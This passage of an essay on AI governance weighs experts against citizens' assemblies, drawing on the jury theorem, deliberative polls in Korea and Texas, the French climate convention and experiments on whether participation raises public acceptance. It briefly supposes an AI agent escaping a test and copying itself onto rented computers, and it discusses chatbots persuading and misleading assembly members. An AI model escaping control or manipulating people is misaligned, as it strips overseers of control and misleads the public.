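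Engineers have no special authority on how much risk to accept for how much benefit, so the doubt about lay people applies only to questions of fact and of means. Suppose officials must decide whether a company may release a model that can answer detailed questions about viruses. How likely the model is to help someone make a dangerous virus is a question of fact. If the officials want to halve that risk, whether blocking some answers would work better than checking users' identities is a question of means, which has a right answer only once someone has chosen the aim.

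People easily confuse facts, means and values. Epidemiology could not show how much education children should lose to prevent Covid infections, yet *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025), in setting out the case for experts, gives lockdowns as an example of scientific expertise necessarily overriding public opinion.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Large votes magnify small biases, so a slightly ill-informed electorate can do much worse than a few experts. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this in 1785, and it applies equally to an assembly. If 101 members choose between two answers and each has an independent 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%. Modestly improving what members know could therefore make the majority much more likely to be right,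 if it raises each member's chance from just below 50% to just above it.

The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't help with questions of values. It also requires that members' mistakes be independent, which they won't be if everyone has heard the same false claim. Suppose all 101 members receive the same briefing, which has an 80% chance of being sound. After a sound briefing, each member has a 60% chance of being right, and after a misleading one, 35%. Each member is still right 55% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 78% of the time. Adding members can't raise that above 80%, because the majority of a large group will almost always be wrong after a misleading briefing.

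Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. In an assembly, for example, the evidence that makes members better informed also gives them the same blind spots. An assembly on AI would probably gain more from a second set of experts with different employers than from another hundred members.

### The argument from diversity

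Hélène Landemore is more optimistic about large groups. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that people who think about a problem in different ways notice things that others miss. Nobody knows in advance which viewpoint the next problem will require, so she would include everyone or, where that is impractical, choose people by lot.

She draws on work by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. Their 2004 computer simulation had problem solvers search for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver could check only three fixed distances ahead, and when it found nothing higher, a teammate took over from the same spot. Teams picked at random usually did better than teams of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers searched in similar ways and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem that people often summarise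 as "diversity trumps ability".

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem was trivial because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The theorem assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver can make progress. A large enough random team will include every kind of solver, so it can't fail. The "best" team consists of copies of the single best solver, who sometimes does fail. Thompson also thought that the random teams in the simulation did well because of their randomness, not their diversity.

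Landemore could drop the theorem and still argue that a diverse group can notice what similar experts miss. Real experts aren't identical, but many AI experts trained in the same few departments and work for the same few companies, so they may well share blind spots. Without the theorem, though, her argument would need evidence about real groups. Hong and Page's model also assumes that all the solvers agree on which of two solutions is better. People who disagree about how to weigh a medical benefit against a small chance of catastrophe don't agree on that, so diversity may help them find new options without helping them choose.

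### Cumbrian sheep farmers

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria. In June the British government banned farmers there from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and said the ban would last three weeks. Its scientists expected the caesium to bind to the soil, as it does in clay, so that new grass would be clean. But the hills are largely peat, where plants can still absorb caesium, so the sheep kept eating contaminated grass. The government soon extended the ban indefinitely, and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

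The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they knew things the scientists needed to know. In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral called bentonite on fenced plots of grass to test whether it would keep caesium out of the sheep grazing there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition inside a fence and spoil the results. The scientists ignored the warning, but later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason the farmers had given.

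The farmers exposed an error in the design of an experiment, but they did not discover the error about caesium in peat, which took more measurements. Many of them also suspected that the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site rather than Chernobyl. Scientists first dismissed this, then accepted that a good part of the caesium predated Chernobyl, coming from weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield, so both sides were partly right.

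The farmers' case is weaker support for random selection than it may seem. They could correct the scientists because they had spent their lives with sheep, and an assembly of 150 people chosen by lot from the whole of Britain would probably not have included one hill farmer. For AI, the equivalent might be a hospital technician who knows that a scanner's software can't be updated until the manufacturer approves the change. A developer needs to hear from her if it expects hospitals to fix security flaws within a week of a model's release, and it would do better to seek her out than to rely on random selection.

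### Two half-built reactors in South Korea

In 2017 South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, suspended work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. After an outcry he promised to follow the result of a deliberative poll, a method devised by the American political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of people, let them study the subject and question experts, and then survey them again. In *Why deliberative polling?*, published in the Korea JoongAng Daily, Fishkin wrote that the choice was "not just a technical decision", since technocrats would have to apply somebody's values.

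The organisers first surveyed about 20,000 people. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, they then chose 500 volunteers from this group who together matched the population in age and gender and the survey results in their views on the reactors. Supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter of a 70-page book, and half the copies put the opponents' chapter first. Independent experts checked the numbers in these chapters but not the other arguments. Over about a month the participants read the book, watched online lectures and sent in questions. In October, 471 of them spent three days together and voted.

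The participants learned a good deal. Kim, Lee and Lim (2018), in *A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process*, report that the average score on a knowledge test rose from 2.8 to 4.8 after the month of study and to 6.0 after the three days. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 36.6% in the first survey to 59.5% in the final vote, and support for stopping rose from 27.6% to 40.5%. Both could rise because more than a third of participants had been undecided and the final question required them to choose.

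These figures are weaker evidence of persuasion than they seem. Among people who already had an opinion in the first survey, 57% wanted to finish the reactors, which is close to the final 59.5%. The deliberation helped undecided people reach a view but hardly changed the balance between the two sides. A telephone poll that ignored the undecided would have given almost the same result, though it would not have shown whether opinion would hold after a month of argument.

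The participants also separated their long-term aim from the immediate choice. Aju Daily, a Korean news outlet, reports that 53.2% of them wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5% to keep it at the same level and 9.7% to expand it. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, infers that many voted to finish the reactors because renewable energy could not replace them quickly enough. That is a sensible judgement about means, and a yes-or-no poll on nuclear power would not have shown it.

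Moon accepted the verdict and let construction resume. He also promised to build no more reactors, but his successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, abandoned that policy in 2022.

Deliberation can go against the nuclear industry's wishes. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean poll with one that Japan's government held in 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, in which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) found that learning during the Korean deliberation deepened political divides. If the dispute had been only about facts, learning should have brought people's views closer together. Participants may have had different values, or they may have remembered best the facts that suited them.

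The method also did less well when Korea tried it on university admissions in 2018. About 490 people compared four sets of rules, and the two most popular finished too close together for the organisers to name a winner. Choi, in *Innovations in Managing Intractable Public Conflicts*, calls the results disappointing. The question of whether to finish building two reactors is much closer to Condorcet's two-answer case than a choice among four sets of rules.

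### What Texans learned about electricity

Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas and neighbouring areas held deliberative polls of their customers, with about 175 to 250 people in each. The average share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% across the eight polls, according to the Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013).

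Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, report a less famous result that is more relevant to technical judgment. Before the meetings, more than half of customers wanted their company to pursue renewable energy first, and only 5% to 25% put energy efficiency first. Afterwards, the share choosing efficiency rose in every poll, while the share choosing renewables often fell, sometimes dramatically. Lehr and colleagues, who watched more than 100 small-group discussions, think customers had realised that renewables could not yet meet all of a company's needs, while efficiency was cheap and easy to start. Customers' answers about what mattered to them, such as a clean environment or a reliable supply, changed much less than their views about how to achieve it.

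The change seems to have lasted. More than a year after its poll, one company asked the participants about a new wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to each monthly bill, and they still approved. But the increase was smaller than many had said they would pay, and Lehr and colleagues warn that people spend less on renewable energy than they promise in surveys.

In 1999 the Texas legislature required electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009, and companies soon built more than 1,000 megawatts of new capacity, most of it wind. Supporters of deliberative polling often credit the polls for this. Lehr and colleagues, who helped run the polls, say it would be disingenuous to give the polls all the credit, because Texas also had strong winds and turbines were getting cheaper.

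The Texan evidence doesn't rule out that people would have learned as much from an ordinary public debate, but a Danish study addresses this. Before Denmark's 2000 referendum on joining the euro, a random sample of Danes took part in a deliberative poll. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that their knowledge rose more than that of the general public, who had only the campaign to learn from. They learned the arguments they disagreed with as well as the ones they liked, and still knew them three months later.

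### From France's climate to American AI

France asked citizens to draft policy, a harder task than choosing between options. In 2019 and 2020, the Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people chosen by lot for seven sessions to work out how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. With help from lawyers and technical experts, they wrote 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to send these "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation.

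He rejected three of them within days, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and Ter-Minassian notes that most of the others never took effect in their original form. In March 2021, the French news site Reporterre counted about a tenth of the proposals as kept unchanged, more than a third as weakened and about half as dropped. The government claimed a much higher total, but it included measures adopted only in part. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a low-carbon journey took less than four hours. The 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours, which exempted most routes.

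A low rate of enactment is evidence of how much power the members had, but it doesn't show whether they judged the technical questions well, because governments can reject a workable proposal for being unpopular. The members left out a carbon tax, which many economists consider the cheapest way to cut emissions, soon after a rise in fuel tax had set off the "yellow vest" protests. They may have misjudged how best to cut emissions, or they may have had a reasonable view about who should bear the cost. Some members also felt that the experts were steering them, so the proposals may not show what they could have done alone.

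There is little evidence on AI itself. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, which Zhang's team organised. Forty randomly selected adults from 21 states met by video for eight days and heard eight computer scientists and ethicists explain AI systems that use health records, browsing histories, photographs of faces and government data. By the end, nearly all of them said they knew enough to tell someone what AI is and does. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when a system causes harm.

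Zhang reports no test of knowledge before and after the meetings, and people often overrate how well they understand something. With 40 participants, the margin of error on any vote is about 15 percentage points. The assembly deliberated more than the thousand people in Collective Constitutional AI, who voted on statements without hearing any evidence. But it considered systems that judge individuals, and its members did not have to decide, for example, whether a safety test had ruled out a dangerous capability.

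### When experts disagree

Assemblies have shown that lay people can learn what experts agree on and use it to choose between options. The hardest task for them is telling which of two disagreeing experts is right. At the Korean meetings, an expert had two minutes to answer a question, an opponent had two minutes to rebut the answer, and the first expert had one minute to respond. Participants could notice an evasive answer in that time, but they could hardly check a calculation.

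In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five ways a novice might decide between rival experts: compare how well they answer each other, find out how many other experts agree, check their qualifications, look for conflicts of interest and examine their past record. A citizens' assembly on AI would struggle with some of these. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for developers or used to, and agreement among them counts for less if they all rely on the same company's tests. But members could check which evaluators had correctly predicted what last year's models would be able to do, even if they didn't understand the reasoning behind the forecasts.

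This gives great power to whoever chooses the experts and writes the question. In Korea, the two sides could reject candidates for the organising committee, and in Texas, a committee of rival interests approved the questions and briefing material. Even so, Kim and colleagues note that the Korean organisers kept people who lived near the reactors out of the voting group, although some spoke on panels. This protected the vote from people with a direct stake, but it also excluded those with the most to lose from an accident and what they knew about living beside a nuclear plant.

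The order of speakers may matter too. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, noticed that many Korean participants called for help for local residents in their final written answers, though the subject had hardly come up until the opponents of the reactors raised it in their last presentation, just before the vote. Kim and Yim conclude that participants gave too much weight to what they had heard most recently. They may be right about those answers, but the question was about what the government should do next, which invites people to think of compensation. The opponents also lost the vote, so the timing can't have helped them much.

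In Korea, only 29 of the 500 participants dropped out. Self-selection probably caused a larger bias, because between two-thirds and three-quarters of the people in the first survey did not volunteer. The organisers corrected for age, gender and opinion, but people who volunteer to study nuclear power for a month may be more patient or more trusting than otherwise similar people.

Discussion can also make a group's judgment worse. In 2005 researchers put about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, into groups with others from their own city. After discussing climate change and other disputed subjects, most groups held more extreme views and their members disagreed less. Deliberative polls try to avoid this by mixing people with different opinions, using moderators and letting everyone answer the final survey privately. The effect of deliberation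 also depends on the subject. Smets and Isernia found that it changed people's beliefs on technical issues such as climate change and made them more nuanced, but strengthened their existing beliefs on emotive issues such as immigration. AI could become a technical issue if an assembly is discussing security tests, or an emotive one if it is discussing the loss of people's jobs.

AI systems may themselves become the greatest threat to an assembly's judgment. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, by Hackenburg and other researchers, found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

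A lobbyist can talk to a few members of an assembly, but a popular chatbot could talk to all of them every night. If it misled them all in the same way, their mistakes would no longer be independent, and even a small effect on each person could turn a reliable majority into an unreliable one. An assembly on AI would also face a conflict of interest, because members might well ask a developer's own model whether that developer was being careful enough.

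Chatbots can patiently explain a technical report to someone who would be embarrassed to ask an expert, so banning them from assemblies might do more harm than good. Organisers could instead hold two assemblies on the same question, with different experts and AI models, and compare the results. If the two reached opposite conclusions about a matter of fact, officials would know not to rely on either.

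## Whether participation and transparency raise acceptance

Even an assembly that judges well has only a few hundred members, and the result affects millions of people who weren't invited. Some supporters of participation expect these people to accept a decision more readily because people like them took part. Some supporters of transparency expect the same if officials decide openly. Both are claims about descriptive legitimacy, so researchers can test them.

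### Fair procedures and favourable outcomes

Procedural justice theory holds that people will accept a decision they dislike if they think the authority made it fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case for it in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities acted fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law.

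Abiri applies this research to AI, citing Tyler's claim that people accept even unwelcome decisions more willingly when they get reasons they can follow. He therefore wants institutions that a country already treats as authoritative to write its AI rules, explain them in terms local people find credible, and offer an impartial review to anyone who objects.

But interviews like Tyler's can't easily separate the effect of the process from that of the outcome. A driver let off with a warning may remember the officer as fair because of the warning. In 2009, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues surveyed 500 articles on procedural justice, as they report in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016). Researchers had varied the procedure themselves in only 52 of the articles, and only three of those 52 looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

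A vignette experiment can separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the outcome. Researchers first ask people what they want, then describe an imaginary decision, choosing at random who made it and what they decided. If people who read about a referendum accept the result more than people who read about a decision by experts, the procedure must be the reason. The gap in acceptance between people who got what they wanted and people who did not shows the effect of the outcome.

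Esaiasson and colleagues ran 18 experiments of this kind in Sweden, most of them about banning religious symbols in schools. In nine others, they gave high-school classes real money, about $290 each on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how the class decided.

In one of the vignettes, adults recruited at Gothenburg's central station gave their answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading that local voters had made the decision, instead of expert administrators, raised the perceived fairness of the process by 0.285. Each extra unit of perceived fairness went with 0.378 more acceptance, so the procedure raised acceptance through perceived fairness by 0.285 × 0.378, or about 0.108. A tiny effect in the other direction reduced the total to 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.397, about four times as much. People also rated the same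 procedure 0.196 fairer when they got the outcome they preferred.

Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as about twice that of the procedure. A simple average of their 27 results gives a much wider gap, 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. Whether experts or elected representatives had decided also rarely made a difference. If that holds for AI, public acceptance can't do much to settle whether expert agencies or legislatures should make the decisions.

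Werner and Marien (2020) are more optimistic in *Process vs. Outcome?*. They used twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden, with a total of 5,352 people. In one vignette, people imagined that their municipality might open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees. In all twelve experiments, people thought a participatory process was fairer than a decision by representatives, even when they disliked the outcome. Werner and Marien argue that this is the right comparison because representatives would otherwise make the decision.

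They are right about the comparison, since an official can choose the procedure but can't give everyone the outcome they want. But their result is about perceived fairness. The other Swedish experiments had also found that procedures can change perceived fairness, and that people who think a process is fair are more willing to accept its result. Those experiments cast doubt on whether officials can raise acceptance much by choosing a different procedure, because the outcome has so much more influence. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years, which a single vignette can't detect.

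### When officials ignore an assembly

Unlike a referendum, a mini-public such as a citizens' assembly leaves out almost all voters. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested whether it still affects the people left out. They asked 1,309 Irish adults about a basic income of €200 a week, then told each of them that the country had decided against what they wanted. A third read that no citizens' assembly had been involved, a third that an assembly had recommended the same decision, and a third that an assembly had sided with them and been overruled. The final decision was made either by parliament or by referendum.

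People who read about an assembly whose advice prevailed thought the process was fairer and were somewhat more willing to accept the result. An overruled assembly still made the process seem slightly fairer but had no clear effect on acceptance. Whether politicians or voters had overruled it made no significant difference. The benefits appeared mainly among people who distrusted politicians, which is encouraging for AI policy because the American polls of 2026 found so much distrust.

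The procedure alone may not explain the increase in acceptance. When the assembly's advice prevailed, its members had also rejected what the respondent wanted. Some respondents may have doubted their own view because ordinary people had studied the idea and turned it down. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders support a mini-public and its conclusions more when they see its members as people like themselves.

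Ignoring a citizens' assembly reduced acceptance in an experiment in Belgium. In the experiment, reported in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022), 3,102 people read imaginary newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 citizens chosen by lot recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. When it adopted neither, people thought the process less fair, were less willing to accept the result and trusted the government less than when it had decided without asking anyone.

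The table converts the main results into percentages of each scale's full range, so that they can be compared.

| Study | Comparison | Perceived fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esaiasson and colleagues, 1,001 Swedes, on a local ban on begging | Preferred outcome or not | +26 | +42 |
| Esaiasson and colleagues, same people | Referendum or local council | +12 | +2 (could be chance) |
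| Germann and colleagues, 1,309 Irish adults | Referendum or parliament | +15 | +12 |
| Germann and colleagues, same people | Assembly's advice followed, or no assembly | +10 | +6 |
| Germann and colleagues, same people | Assembly overruled, or no assembly | +5 | +1 (could be chance) |
| Van Dijk and Lefevere, 3,102 Belgians | Assembly's advice followed, or no assembly | +11 | +8 |
| Van Dijk and Lefevere, same people | Assembly ignored, or no assembly | −11 | −9 |

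The Irish and Belgian results for ignored assemblies differ, perhaps because Irish people have seen their governments follow some assemblies' recommendations and drop others. Flanders has held few assemblies, so a government that set one up may have seemed to be promising to listen. The samples also differ, as the Belgian one had too many men, older people and graduates.

Adopting only some of an assembly's proposals may lower public acceptance. In Belgium, adopting one of two proposed measures lowered it by 0.15 to 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the question. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 mini-publics in which governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50% and none in 10%. If the Belgian effects held in every case, acceptance would rise by 0.45 points in 40% of cases, fall by 0.53 in 10%, and fall by 0.15 to 0.32 in the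 remaining half. The average change would be close to zero, between a gain of 0.05 and a loss of 0.03.

Requiring officials to follow the advice would avoid this, but the public doesn't seem to want that either. Bächtiger's *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* reports conjoint experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland. People chose between imaginary assemblies that differed at random in several features, such as size and powers, so that researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. In all three countries people found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them real power. They preferred large assemblies, and recommendations that a large majority of members supported.

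Choosing members by lot also doesn't seem to win extra acceptance. In a survey experiment reported in Jacobs and Kaufmann's *The right kind of participation?*, people thought a process with a mini-public was more legitimate than one with no participation, but no more legitimate than one that anybody could join. An organiser who cared only about acceptance would therefore have little reason to pay for a lottery. A lottery may still produce a more representative body, since an open process can attract mostly people with strong views, as the British debate on GM crops did.

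### Assemblies that few people have heard of

In these experiments, everyone reads about the assembly just before answering, but real assemblies reach a much smaller share of the public. In *Climate assemblies and the public*, Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2025) surveyed the public about two national assemblies, Climate Assembly UK and Scotland's Climate Assembly. Both had attracted media coverage, but few people knew about either. People broadly liked the idea of such assemblies, including some who weren't worried about climate change.

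Newspaper coverage is part of the explanation. *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, a Scottish Government research report on an earlier assembly about the country's future, counted the articles about that assembly. The *Sun*, *Mail*, *Mirror* and *Express* together reached almost 11 million people a month but published only 14 of the articles, about 6%. Most of the coverage was in papers with much smaller readerships.

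Ireland is an exception. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, and about half knew basic facts such as how its members were chosen. The assembly discussed abortion, and a referendum followed, so people had a reason to pay attention.

Any effect on acceptance across the country is smaller when few people have heard of the assembly. In the Irish experiment, an assembly whose advice prevailed raised acceptance by about 0.58 points on a ten-point scale. If only one person in five had heard of it, the average gain across the country would be about 0.12 points. People who hear of an assembly may also differ from those who don't. Paulis, Elstub and colleagues note in *Who Hears the Voices of the People?* that most research on public reactions relies on experiments, and that the few studies of real climate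 assemblies each looked at a single case. They compare awareness in five countries to fill part of that gap.

A developer could tell hundreds of millions of users about an assembly on AI overnight by putting a notice in its chatbot. That would solve the problem of awareness, but the developer could also choose how to describe the assembly and whether to mention advice it had rejected.

### Openness and public trust

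Transparency has a mixed record too. The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and three colleagues (2014) used vignettes about decisions in schools to compare open meetings with closed ones. Openness could raise acceptance of the procedure, but closed meetings usually did just as well if the decision-makers carefully explained themselves afterwards. Open meetings did better only when the participants came close to the ideal of deliberative theorists, listening and giving each other reasons.

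In another experiment that year, de Fine Licht found that transparency was less likely to help when a decision involved trade-offs with human life and well-being. Many people are uncomfortable with such trade-offs, which an open process makes harder to ignore. Deciding whether to release a medical AI tool that slightly raises the risk of a pandemic would involve such a trade-off, so publishing the reasoning might well make people angrier, even if it were sound.

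Transparency can also lower people's opinion of officials. In a 2010 experiment, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch scholar of public administration, varied how much people saw of the minutes of a local council's meetings. Those who saw the full minutes thought the council was less competent than those who saw none did, and those who saw a restricted version thought it was less honest. In 2017 he and two colleagues reviewed 187 studies of government transparency published between 1990 and 2015. Transparency had a fairly good record of increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption, but the results for trust and legitimacy were much less consistent.

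Explanations may work better than records, but only if people believe them. In a separate study combining a survey experiment with a real case, Esaiasson found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. But people who didn't get the decision they wanted were very reluctant to accept that anyone had listened to them.

Disclosure can even make people give up on politics. Monika Bauhr and Marcia Grimes (2014), political scientists at the University of Gothenburg, compared countries to see whether transparency leads to indignation, which might make people demand reform, or to resignation. In highly corrupt countries, more transparency went with less trust in institutions and less political interest and involvement. They argue that people who learn that corruption is everywhere conclude that their own protest would achieve nothing. The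 comparison can't prove that transparency caused the resignation, since countries that open up may differ in other ways. The finding may also apply less to the United States, which is far less corrupt than the countries where the association was strongest.

If AI developers published an incident report every month and no regulator or court ever acted on one, readers might learn mainly that nobody was in charge. Resignation is also hard to tell from acceptance in a survey. Esaiasson and colleagues measured acceptance by asking people how willing they were to "accept and comply with" a decision, and someone who thinks resistance is pointless might give a high score.

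### Experiments involving AI

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They judged the process and results of joint decisions about as favourably as those of decisions by politicians alone, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

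Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) had 1,850 Germans read about public deliberation run with help from either people or AI. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. Organisers who use AI to sort proposals, as Taiwan did in its assembly on fraudulent advertisements, may therefore lose some of the acceptance they hoped to gain through participation.

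Neither experiment shows whether participation would make people more willing to accept a decision about AI itself. To test that, researchers could first ask people whether a developer should release a model that is very good at finding security flaws. They would then tell them, at random, that the company had released it or had delayed it for a year, and describe one of five procedures:

- The company decided privately.
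- The company decided alone but published its test results and reasons.
- The company followed the advice of a citizens' assembly.
- The company overruled the assembly.
- The company followed an assembly's advice after wording the question so that the members could not recommend a delay.

The last version would appear only with a release, and respondents would at first read only that the company had followed the assembly. The researchers would later tell them how the company had worded the question and measure their acceptance again. If a rigged assembly raised acceptance as much as a genuine one until people learned of the rigging, acceptance would depend partly on their ignorance.

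Such a study would need about 1,570 people per procedure, or about 7,900 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two procedures. Researchers should also survey the participants again months later and give them a chance to sign a real petition, because agreeing with a sentence in a survey takes little effort.

A vignette would still not address the problem of awareness. If a government held a real assembly on AI, researchers could mail a summary of its work to a random half of 10,000 households and survey all of them after the government had responded. That would measure the effect of hearing about a real assembly, including any disappointment if the government ignored the assembly.

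### Acceptance that nobody has earned

People sometimes think a process is fairer when they get to speak, even if what they say can't change anything. In 1990 the psychologist Allan Lind and two colleagues set students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented too late to affect the target still thought the process was fairer than those who couldn't comment did. Esaiasson and colleagues quote the researcher Robert MacCoun's warning that the wish for fair procedures leaves people "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

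A chance to speak can also make a decision-maker seem less fair. Van Dijk and Lefevere describe an experiment by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse in which one person divided $20, kept $17 and gave the respondent $3. Respondents thought this person was less fair if they had been able to speak before the division. Speaking without affecting the outcome may please people when the decision-maker seems impartial but insult them when the decision-maker is plainly selfish. A developer deciding whether to release a profitable model looks more like the person who kept $17, so participation-washing may be riskier for companies than critics assume.

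Reassuring people, even successfully, does not give anyone the right to decide. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues that legitimacy requires citizens to demand justifications from those in power, and that mini-publics can undermine this by serving the authorities. The criticism is too sweeping for an assembly that can publicly reject a government's plan, but it fits one that a company sets up to calm its critics. The Baby Tooth Survey probably made people less willing to accept nuclear tests than the Atomic Energy Commission's reassurances about fallout did, but it gave them better grounds for judging whether the tests should continue.

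## Whether participation can work with speed and secrets

The Baby Tooth Survey published its first results almost three years after it began collecting teeth. A frontier developer can release many models in that time, so sceptics expect public participation in AI to come too late. They add that some facts an assembly would need are dangerous to publish, and that rivals abroad won't wait for the assembly's report.

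Amodei worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move too slowly for AI, and compares them to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some politicians share his worry. In a New York State Assembly (2026) letter of 4 September, they asked frontier developers to negotiate a shared limit on their pace that outsiders could verify. They still wanted laws, but expected AI to advance too fast for the limit to wait for legislation.

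### How many models appear while an assembly meets

On 27 June 2017, South Korea's government announced a public deliberation on two half-built reactors, and the organisers reported 115 days later, on 20 October. The members of France's climate convention finished 423 days after President Macron announced it on 25 April 2019, although strikes and the pandemic accounted for some of that time.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, about one version every 80 days. At that rate, Anthropic alone would release one or two new versions during an assembly as quick as Korea's and about five during one as slow as France's.

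So an assembly can't approve each release, but some decisions stay useful longer than others. Advice on which chemistry questions Fable 5.1 should refuse may be useless once Fable 5.2 is out, while a judgment about how much risk of mass death to accept for faster drug discovery could last for years. People's values can also change, for instance if AI cures a common cancer or puts millions out of work, so an assembly's decisions should probably expire after a year or two.

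The EU's AI Act took more than twice as long as a 14-month assembly, so the concern that assemblies are too slow applies to parliaments as well.

### Dividing the work

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and starts copying itself onto rented computers. Engineers have hours to find out how the agent escaped, and describing the flaw to 150 members of an assembly could help someone else exploit it. Officials may have to order a cloud company to cut off thousands of customers that night. An assembly can't usefully investigate the escape or decide which customers to cut off. But a year earlier it could have decided that officials may shut down businesses' computers for up to three days in such an emergency, but may never shut down a hospital's. Afterwards it could check whether officials had kept to those limits.

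If the work is divided this way, somebody still has to turn the public's values into instructions. If an assembly tells officials to prevent any "serious" loss of control, whoever defines "serious" makes much of the decision. The emergency may also be one that nobody foresaw. A review can come decades too late, as the Church Committee's did for the copying of telegrams. A law could set the date of the review in advance, for example 60 days after any emergency order, so that officials could not keep postponing the review.

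A standing assembly would save the months it takes to recruit and teach new members. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 citizens since 2019. They serve for 18 months, choose subjects for separate citizens' assemblies and track what parliament does with the recommendations. The region has only about 80,000 people, and its council mostly deals with matters such as care and housing. For AI, a body of 100 people serving two-year terms could replace 25 of them every six months, so that 75 would always have some experience.

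But lobbyists would have two years to get to know the members of a standing assembly. The members might also come to share the outlook of the officials who brief them. Drawing a smaller group from the 100 by lot for each case would make lobbying harder, but it would not prevent a shared outlook if all 100 had learned from the same experts.

### Secrets and juries

American jury practice makes it hard to argue that ordinary people can never be trusted with dangerous information. Jurors can see classified evidence at trial without a security clearance, under security procedures that the chief justice issued after a 1980 law on such evidence. Grand juries, which decide whether prosecutors may charge someone with a serious federal crime, consist of 16 to 23 local people who hear the evidence in private and must keep it secret.

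Grand juries are less encouraging as a check on power. In 2010 federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. Prosecutors drop many weak cases beforehand, but grand jurors also usually hear only the prosecution's side. The secret surveillance court has a similar weakness. A panel with access to secrets about AI would need someone whose job was to argue against the company or agency appearing before it.

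A larger panel is more likely to represent the whole population, but also more likely to leak. If each member has a 0.5% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with 12 members and 39% with 100. But a group that makes up 10% of the population has a 28% chance of being left off a panel of 12, and almost no chance of being left off a panel of 100. It may be sensible to have a large assembly that works in public and a small panel, drawn from it by lot, that sees the secret evidence and tells the others whether the public account is accurate.

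Security checks would make even a large panel less representative, because officials might reject people with foreign relatives, debts or a record of protest. Members would also need the right to announce their conclusion without the agency's permission. Otherwise, like Senator Wyden, they could be unable to tell the public what they knew.

### Landemore's three tiers

The plan that Landemore published in August 2026 has three tiers, and the slower ones go ahead only if there is time:

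1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do and what it should never be allowed to do. AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
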